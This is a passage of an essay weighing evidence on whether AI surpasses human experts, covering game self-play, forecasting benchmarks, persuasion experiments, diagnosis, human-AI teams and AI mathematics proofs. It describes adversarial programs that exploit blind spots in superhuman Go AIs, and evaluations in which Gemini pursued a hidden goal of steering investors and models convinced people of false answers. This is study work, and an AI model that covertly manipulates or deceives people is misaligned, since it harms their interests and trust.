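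Board games suit this method unusually well. A program can simulate a game exactly from its rules, so it can play millions of games at almost no risk, and every game has a clear result. Nobody can simulate a peace negotiation that accurately. Genewein and colleagues suggest that language models could use a similar loop, in which a model spends a long time improving its answers and then trains on the improved ones. This would still require some way to judge which answers were better.

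### Rewards for answers that a computer can check

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check a model's answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, contrasts such automatic checks with an earlier method, in which people compare a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. That method reintroduces a human limit in another form, because a model gets no credit for an answer whose merits the human judges cannot recognise. Automatic checking became central to "reasoning" models between 2024 and 2026, starting with systems such as OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

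In the simplest version, the model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, as *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains. A common method has the model attempt each problem several times. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning in the correct attempts more likely and that in the wrong ones less likely.

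If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. This is why people dispute whether the method adds ability or only brings out what the "base model", the model before this training, could already do.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared base models with models trained by reinforcement learning, measuring whether at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when given many. For example, a base model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 60 per cent makes the model far more useful, but the base model could already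 solve the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that ordinary training might not get past this limit because problems just beyond a model's ability produce no successful attempts to learn from.

Two replies appeared in 2025. Wen and colleagues objected that base models often reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, which can easily happen by luck in 256 attempts. They added that trained models keep their lead when the reasoning must also be correct. In a project called ProRL, Nvidia researchers trained a model for much longer and on more varied problems. It solved some problems that the base model failed however many times it tried.

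The newest work mostly looks for ways past the limit. According to the curriculum paper, a model needs some outside structure before rewards can teach it anything about problems it always fails. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple skills can produce complex chains of reasoning that the base model did not have. For example, if a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it completes the whole chain about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95 per cent a step, it does so 36 per cent of the time. Even if training only sharpened 20 old skills, the model can now solve a problem that it would almost never have solved before.

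So Yue and colleagues' result applies to one way of training and is not a general limit. Even if they are right about that method, it may still bring out a great deal from a model that already knows a little about everything. A more lasting restriction is the need for automatic checking, which *SARL* (2026) calls a "bottleneck of verifiability".

### How long programs took to pass the human range

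Histories of game-playing programs are evidence against two ideas. The first is the imitation ceiling, which would make human level a natural stopping point. The second is that AI will pass through human level almost at once. The argument for this is that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the difference between an average person and a genius must be tiny compared with the range of possible minds.

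Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). They had a rating of around 800 in 1957, and in 2006 the best program reached 2,902, above the best human rating. Go took more than 30 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* estimates that draughts took about 38. Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) found that programs for that video game took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level, which is not clearly superhuman. In image classification, AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

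Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate after they passed the human champions. Judging by their ratings, they gained about 43 points a year until 2006 and about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when the best program was rated 3,558. The early ratings are rough, and ratings from games between computers may not match human ones exactly, but there is no sign of a plateau at human level. Draughts programs did face a limit. In 2007, only 13 years after a program drew six games with the world champion, researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

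Progress can still look sudden to people who only watch the top of the human range. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that Go programs took six months to go from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating a world champion. In the decades before that, they had been improving within the amateur range.

AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects the argument from similar brains. Small differences between people can have large effects because damaging a random part of a machine can easily make it worse, but this does not mean the machine is easy to improve.

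These decades are a poor guide to how long general AI will take to cross the human range, though. People spent most of that time waiting for faster computers and inventing better methods. Once AlphaZero's method existed, a program went from random moves to superhuman chess in hours. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cautions that most of its examples are board games, and that general intelligence may behave differently. The games are better evidence that human level is not a special point, since there is no reason for a steadily improving program to stop there.

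### How people beat superhuman Go programs

Go programs also show that a system can be far better than people on average and still have weaknesses that people can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run copies of KataGo to see how it would respond to any position. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

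When KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, which puts it well above the best human level, the adversary won 97 per cent of its games. When KataGo searched 10 million steps per move, which takes more than an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays so badly that human amateurs beat it.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned this strategy from the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage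 with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developers tried to fix the problem by adding such positions to its training. The original adversary then stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 per cent of games against the repaired program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested more repairs:

| Version of KataGo or similar program | Search steps per move | Games won by a new adversary |
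|---|---|---|
| KataGo of May 2024, after more training on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 512 | 81% |
| A program with a different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games against the second program won only 4 per cent when that program searched 4,096 steps, though another adversary won 42 per cent at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also found that blocking any one known attack took few resources, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. They suspect self-play is partly responsible for the remaining weaknesses, because a program that plays only against itself never faces an opponent that plays differently.

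Adam Gleave, who managed the research, says in Scientific American that the team has started calling such programs "typically superhuman". Weaknesses like this one could either help or hurt people facing a hostile AI. They might find a blind spot that makes up for their lower ability. But professionals had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this blind spot. A machine found it, with access to a copy of the program and a lot of computing power. Defenders who rely on AI would have blind spots too, and an attacker would need only one that they hadn't fixed.

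### Whether machines can form new concepts

Genewein and colleagues discuss another possible limit, the "abstraction barrier" hypothesized by their coauthor Alexander Lerchner. Language models learn from concepts that people have formed and put into words. They may be able to recombine these concepts but not form fundamentally new ones, in which case they would be superhuman only in speed and memory.

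The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical model trained only on science written before Isaac Newton. It would have as much text as today's models, but no calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. That seems right, but no person of that period could have done so either. Many scientists worked for more than two centuries to get there, using telescopes, experiments and each other's results. A fairer comparison would give the model the same time and instruments.

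AlphaZero offers some evidence about whether a neural network can form concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that corresponded to chess ideas. They kept the ideas that another network could learn from examples and that seemed absent from human games. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these ideas, studied the moves AlphaZero would have chosen, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

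The study is good evidence against the broadest version of the barrier, that neural networks can only rearrange human ideas. It is weaker evidence about language models, because AlphaZero found its concepts through self-play rather than by reading. People had also supplied the board, the pieces and the rules, whereas Lerchner's hypothesis is about forming concepts from raw observations of the world. The grandmasters' progress suggests that experts can learn at least some of what a superhuman machine discovers, which supports those who expect people to keep up. AI Impacts likewise thinks that the highest human chess rating, Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs to learn from.

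Training language models on checkable answers is closer to how AlphaZero learned, because the models can discover methods that no one has written down. The new mathematical proofs by AI show that such models can go beyond their training data, but a proof can be new without containing a new concept. If an AI introduced a definition of its own and mathematicians then found they needed it, that would be stronger evidence against the barrier.

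## How AI compares with experts, and with experts who use AI

Few jobs resemble Go, so games don't settle whether AI can outperform experts at real work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think both tasks leave little room for improvement, because chance decides much of the outcome and trained people already do about as well as anyone could. Scott Alexander, who usually disagrees with them, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that this makes forecasting a good test. If AI stops improving once it matches the best human forecasters, it may also stop at human level in persuasion and research. There is less reason to expect a limit elsewhere if it goes far beyond them.

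### Forecasting

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of rain on each of ten days and it rains on eight, the score is 0.2² = 0.04 for each wet day and 0.8² = 0.64 for each dry one, which averages 0.16. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. If the weather is random, with an 80 per cent chance of rain every day, this forecaster has no room to improve, because nobody can expect to score better than 0.16, however intelligent they are.

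The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with people on ForecastBench, an ongoing test whose questions have no known answers yet. Half are "dataset questions" about numbers such as share prices and interest rates. The other half are "market questions" from sites where people bet on events or estimate how likely the events are. The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

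In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41 per cent of the time. It also ranked above them on market questions, which no AI had done before. An earlier extrapolation in the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had put parity in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

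Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises the main objections. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objections are reasonable. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions, with scores statistically adjusted for difficulty. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. Some market questions are about matters of record, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July ever measured, rather than the unfamiliar political situations that clients ask about.

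Another objection is that a system can do well on market questions by copying the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, and forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used 423,396 forecasts to work out how much AI adds beyond the market price. On a scale where always saying 50 per cent scores 50 and perfection scores 100, the institute's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price. Of 527 entries with enough data, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none beat it clearly enough to rule out luck across so many tests. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices.

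This counts against most of the AI entries, but not against the claim of parity at the top. Vaticinus Research, a little-known group, came to a similar conclusion about ordinary models in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), and found that superforecasters added much more. A market price is a demanding standard because it combines the judgement of many people who have money or reputation at stake.

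The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but on 19 November *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July result. The forecasting site Metaculus has run live contests, which avoid relying on an old human baseline. Its ten professional forecasters compete as a team against a team of the ten best bots. The bots lost by about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, when 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, Metaculus found that the gap had shrunk to 1.25 points, with an uncertainty range that included a small lead for the bots. On 1 December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a summer gap of 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

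Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer contest. This is a better result for the professionals than it first appears, because with 274 bots, luck should have lifted a few well above their real ability. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots were first, fourth and fifth in a separate contest, the summer Metaculus Cup, on 20 August. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people.

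AI seems to be weaker at conditional questions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. These questions matter more for strategy, because a planner wants to know what each option would lead to. AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago. The experts Alexander spoke to thought it was still behind top superforecasters.

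Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasting so far, because AI now matches trained people but is not meaningfully ahead of them. We can't tell from the bots' recent scores whether AI will stay at that level, since a system that is about to surpass people also has to match them first. Even at equal accuracy, AI has changed who can get a good forecast. Alexander paid $8 for one that took five minutes and drew on 212 sources, while a team of superforecasters can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

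### Changing opinions

AI has gone further in persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found in an experiment that talking to Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed people's views no more than watching a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement. By March 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) had tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than standard advertisements.

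The largest experiment of 2025 tested what makes a model persuasive by having 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions by up to 27 per cent. Both probably mattered more than the model's size or information about the listener, but they also made the model's claims less accurate.

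Advertisements are a weak comparison for AI because they can't respond to what people say. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled debaters. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, and the most persuasive could win £1,000.

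| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |

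AI won mainly by giving people more information. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers forced the AI to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

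This makes AI superhuman at changing opinions in a text conversation, though not sentence for sentence. Its lead might be smaller in speech, because listeners can take in only so many words a minute and canvassers can normally also use their faces and voices. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

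### Getting people to act against their interests

A change in someone's opinion is poor evidence of how they will behave. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people in total, in which AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the instructions to the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and filling a conversation with information helped change opinions but did not help get signatures. Most of the people the AI persuaded to sign already sympathised with the cause.

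AI can still beat professionals at getting people to act. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each listener a £1 bonus and had either AI or professional canvassers try to persuade them to donate from it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

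Giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly against a person's interests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether AI can persuade people to act against their interests. It reports Google DeepMind's tests on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In one test, Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal of steering people towards one of two invented investment funds. People could then stake a small bonus on their choice, and more did so after talking to Gemini than after reading cards that argued for the same fund. Telling Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, made no significant difference to how many staked the bonus. In a similar test with food supplements, AI did not significantly change what people spent. Neither fund was clearly a bad choice, and the tests included no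 human persuaders.

Quizzes provide more direct evidence. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models were better than people at convincing others of false answers as well as true ones. The listeners were playing for a reward, so believing a false answer cost them money. But the human persuaders were not professionals, and people may give up a quiz answer far more easily than their savings.

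An AI that is not trying to persuade people may have no effect on their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided how to divide a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. They gave the charity an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and chance could explain the differences. ChatGPT was no more influential than the human advisers, even though people rated it as much more trustworthy and convincing.

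So nobody has properly tested Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion as worded. That would require trained persuaders, preferably with AI tools of their own, and a request for a real sacrifice. But their reason for the prediction, that people are already near the limit of what persuasion can do, now looks weak, because a chatbot raised three times as much in donations as professional fundraisers did.

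### Medicine and research judgement

The gap between AI and experts is larger in medical diagnosis than in debate. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests until they reached a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and doctors with reference materials were right 36 per cent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent.

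The hard cases exaggerate what AI would add to a hospital, because a generalist would refer those patients to specialists, and no one doctor is an expert in every field the cases cover. The emergency cases are a fairer test of everyday work, and AI still led by 33 points on them. But simulated patients give clear answers and don't need to be examined, so these results measure the ability to reason from findings, not the ability to obtain them.

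Research also requires judging what is worth trying. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this in *TasteVal* (October 2026), using eight open-ended problems in AI research. A model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent ran them all, so programming skill did not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 experts. AI's efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

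In *TASTE*, by contrast, which Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, AI models did worse than people at choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs of proposals, the best model agreed with expert judgements 60 per cent of the time (about 55 pairs), compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Random guessing would do at least as well as that model about 4 per cent of the time, so if several models take the test, one may well score this high by luck. It is therefore not very surprising that newer models scored near chance or below it when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November.

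In *TasteVal*, a model can change course after seeing the results of its experiments, and its success depends on what it finds. In *TASTE*, it gives a single opinion before anyone has done the research, and it is marked right only if it agrees with experts. A model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks where it disagreed with them, though this may not explain scores near chance. AI seems to be good at working through problems that give feedback, but there is no good evidence yet that it can tell which problems matter. If that remains the case, people would still have to choose the problems, though AI could be far better than they are at all the work that follows.

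### Why people with AI may be the right comparison

All these comparisons are between AI and people who mostly had no AI. Grace argues that AI should be compared with people who have the best tools available, including AI systems that do not pursue goals of their own. This is a reason to doubt Gap, the premise that people with AI tools will not keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt it, and expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and checking AI.

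A person using an AI can do worse than the AI alone. They could match it by accepting every answer, but to beat it they must know when to overrule it. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a doctor reviews them all. If the doctor corrects 4 of the 10 errors but also overrules 8 of the 90 right answers, the team scores 86. A reviewer raises the score only by correcting more answers than they wrongly overrule. If the AI improves to 99, only one error is left to correct, so a doctor who wrongly overrules just two answers lowers the score.

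*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination usually beat both when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person usually lowered the score when the AI was better. Teams also did relatively better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI is now better than people at many more tasks, so the person probably lowers the score in more of today's teams.

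Many studies that seem to favour teams of people and AI compare them only with people working without AI. This is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to buy AI for its doctors, but it can't show whether the doctors improve on what the AI does alone.

### Chess and Go players after AI

Chess shows how a person's contribution can disappear. In 2005, two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a tournament on the website Playchess in which players could use any computers they liked. They used three ordinary computers and finished ahead of grandmasters who also had machines, because they were good at choosing positions for the programs to examine and deciding which program to trust. Chess programs could already beat the best unaided players, so people remained useful for some years after machines had passed them. As the programs improved, people had less and less to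 correct. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days over a move, nearly all top-level games are now draws.

People can also learn from AI and then play better without it. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a Go program to judge 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had hardly changed for decades, but it rose soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also made more novel moves, and these were better than the novel moves of earlier years. So the previous human standard was not a biological limit, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the best programs are still far ahead of people, apart from blind spots like the one in KataGo.

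The debaters' coaching is a less encouraging example. Hackenburg and colleagues let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. Their messages became 19 per cent longer and contained 54 per cent more factual claims, but they became only about one point more persuasive, which could have been due to chance. A Go player can use an idea learned from a machine at human speed, but to match the AI the debaters needed to write five times as much in a hundredth of the time, which no coaching could teach them.

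### When a person helps and when a person gets in the way

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and those with only their usual resources scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the second group, so the doctors with access to it gained little of its advantage. They had no special training in using it, and such training might have helped.

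Patients did even worse in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025), a study of 1,298 people. Given a full description of a case, the models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People using the same models named one in fewer than 35 per cent of cases, no better than people without them. The people using models often left out important details or did not follow good suggestions. They controlled what information the AI received, so a better model might not have helped much unless it was also better at asking questions.

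A Swedish trial of breast screening divided the work more successfully. Software rated the risk in each scan and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest risk, where a second opinion was most likely to matter. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that among nearly 106,000 women, this method found 29 per cent more cancers than having two radiologists read every scan, with 44 per cent fewer readings. The trial did not test the software alone, so we cannot tell from it how much the radiologists added.

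People also need to find out when the AI is wrong. Jones and colleagues had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with an AI that always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable AI 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without that information, they could not tell from the conversation which AI to trust, and followed the unreliable one 48 per cent of the time and the reliable one 38 per cent. In another of the experiments, people followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent.

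People often have the most to add to AI's work on long, loosely defined tasks, where it is also hardest for them to tell whether they are helping. On these tasks a person often knows things that the AI doesn't, such as what a client really wants. This may be part of the reason most code changes at Google DeepMind still need a person to steer or contribute. But feedback on such tasks can be slow. A programmer whose code crashes sees the problem within seconds, while someone who relies on AI to choose a military strategy or a line of research may wait years to learn whether the choice was good.

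Using AI may also weaken the skills that people would need to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one growth in 28 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in only 22 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

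These results do not support the idea that a person who reviews each of an AI's decisions will keep pace with an AI that has no reviewer. Once the AI is clearly better than the person, reviewing its decisions takes time and may make them worse. Attackers who skip review would then have an advantage over defenders who require it.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that defenders do not need to review each decision. A bank's staff can tell an AI which systems to protect, test it beforehand, limit what it can do and let it work, much as a company's owners rely on engineers whose work they could not do. This is a better defence of the claim that people will keep up, because it does not depend on human skill at the task. It does require that the defenders' AI be as good as the attackers' and that people can trust it to act without them.

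## Results that people with the same tools had not reached

Most comparisons between AI and experts use tasks that somebody can already do, such as diagnosing an illness that doctors have since identified. Unsolved problems are a better test of Power, the premise that greater ability provides methods and tools that people lack. Everyone who works on a famous conjecture can read the same published mathematics, none of which contains a proof. An AI that proves it has therefore done something that people with the same knowledge had not.

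An AI that reaches a new result may still be adding only faster work. Suppose a proof requires checking 10,000 special cases, each of which would take a competent mathematician a day. Nobody wants to spend 27 years on that, so an AI that does it overnight gets a new result without a new idea. A large enough team of people could have done the same. A new insight, by contrast, is an idea that people would not have reached just by working longer along known lines.

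### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard formula for estimating that count is off by only about 38,000. The hypothesis puts a limit on the formula's error. For primes below a trillion the limit is about 1.1 million, and it grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number being counted up to. In Riemann's own version, all the important zeros of a function called the zeta function lie on a single line.

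In August 2026 Anthropic described how an employee had told an unreleased Claude model to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros of the zeta function obey the hypothesis, where the best previous figure was 41.6 per cent. In October AI proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the strip that contains them. Human experts have since worked through that argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

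On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it only in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The proof has 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. The next day the volunteers who maintain Lean and its main library certified it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, then ran the proof through several checking programs written by different people in different languages.

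*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of Alpöge's announcement, which describes who did what. The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the problem. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution he wanted to count. If a polynomial of degree 100 is zero ten times over at each solution, there can be at most ten solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero "many times over". Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a similar setting for the real problem. This led Alpöge and Claude to consider a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which would supply one of the missing repetitions. Claude then suggested making the chain about √*X* links long when counting primes up to *X*, which means a million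 links for primes up to a trillion.

Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he admits he has little mastery of the mathematics used in the later steps. He works for the company that makes Claude, and outsiders cannot check who thought of what. But the idea of such a long chain of steps is at least a possible new insight. It is weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier, the suggestion that language models cannot form fundamentally new concepts, because people had invented theta lifts decades earlier.

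### How much the mathematician mattered

Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that AI could not have done this alone, because an exceptionally talented mathematician who also understood AI guided it for months. The failed attempt in August fits this view, but it also fits the view that the August model was not good enough, since both the model and the amount of guidance may have changed by November. The number theorist who writes as Persiflage (2026) says in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that it is unclear to them how much of Alpöge's success came from skill with AI and how much from better models and more computing power, "but surely some of both".

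Other results needed much less guidance. In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a set of polynomial formulas can be run in reverse. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts that another mathematician had suggested the problem and that the model worked on it during the football World Cup final. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results from an unreleased model, most of which needed only a single prompt.

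The fact that a person directed the AI does little to support the objection from equal access. Mathematicians as able as Alpöge had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, and the difference in 2026 was the AI. If one skilled person with an AI can get further than generations of skilled people without one, then the harm such a person could do is not limited to what skilled people have done before. Human direction matters more to what an AI could do without help. It also gives some support to the view that people will keep up, since a person was still contributing to the hardest work in November 2026.

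But keeping up requires access to the same AI. Alpöge used an internal model, as Tao (2026) points out in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, so mathematicians elsewhere did not have the tool that found the proof. The closest thing to a rival proof without AI is a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models found problems in the draft within about eight hours. If Masullo's approach can be repaired, people without AI were closer to a proof than they seemed, and Claude's contribution would look more like reaching a proof sooner.

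### Whether AI only solves the easy problems

Anyone who tries enough problems will solve some, so a list of successes alone is weak evidence of ability. For its October release, OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had tried. The model attempted about 4,000 and produced solutions or progress on 372, or about 9 per cent. OpenAI wrote these up in 722 manuscripts and withdrew three within a day because of an error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

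About 45 per cent of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with Lean code, according to a November post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project blog. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes running all of this code and finding it internally consistent. Consistent code may still not prove the theorem its manuscript states, and Torres notes that many of the results had not yet undergone the tests Buzzard recommends for checking this. People must check the manuscripts without code, which will take much longer, so more withdrawals are likely.

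The model made progress on only 9 per cent of the 4,000 problems it tried. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. If the failed attempts took the same amount, the model used the equivalent of about 12,000 hours in total, or 32 for each problem on which it made progress. Few mathematicians would expect to make progress on an open problem every 32 hours, even if they could choose from 4,000.

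Selection explains the proof of the Riemann hypothesis less well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, grants that AI might earlier have been solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but says that people had named this one in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign. Forecasters did not think it was easy either. A week before the announcement, Metaculus forecast a proof in 2035. Superforecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that another of the seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize, would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

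### Insight and effort in mathematics

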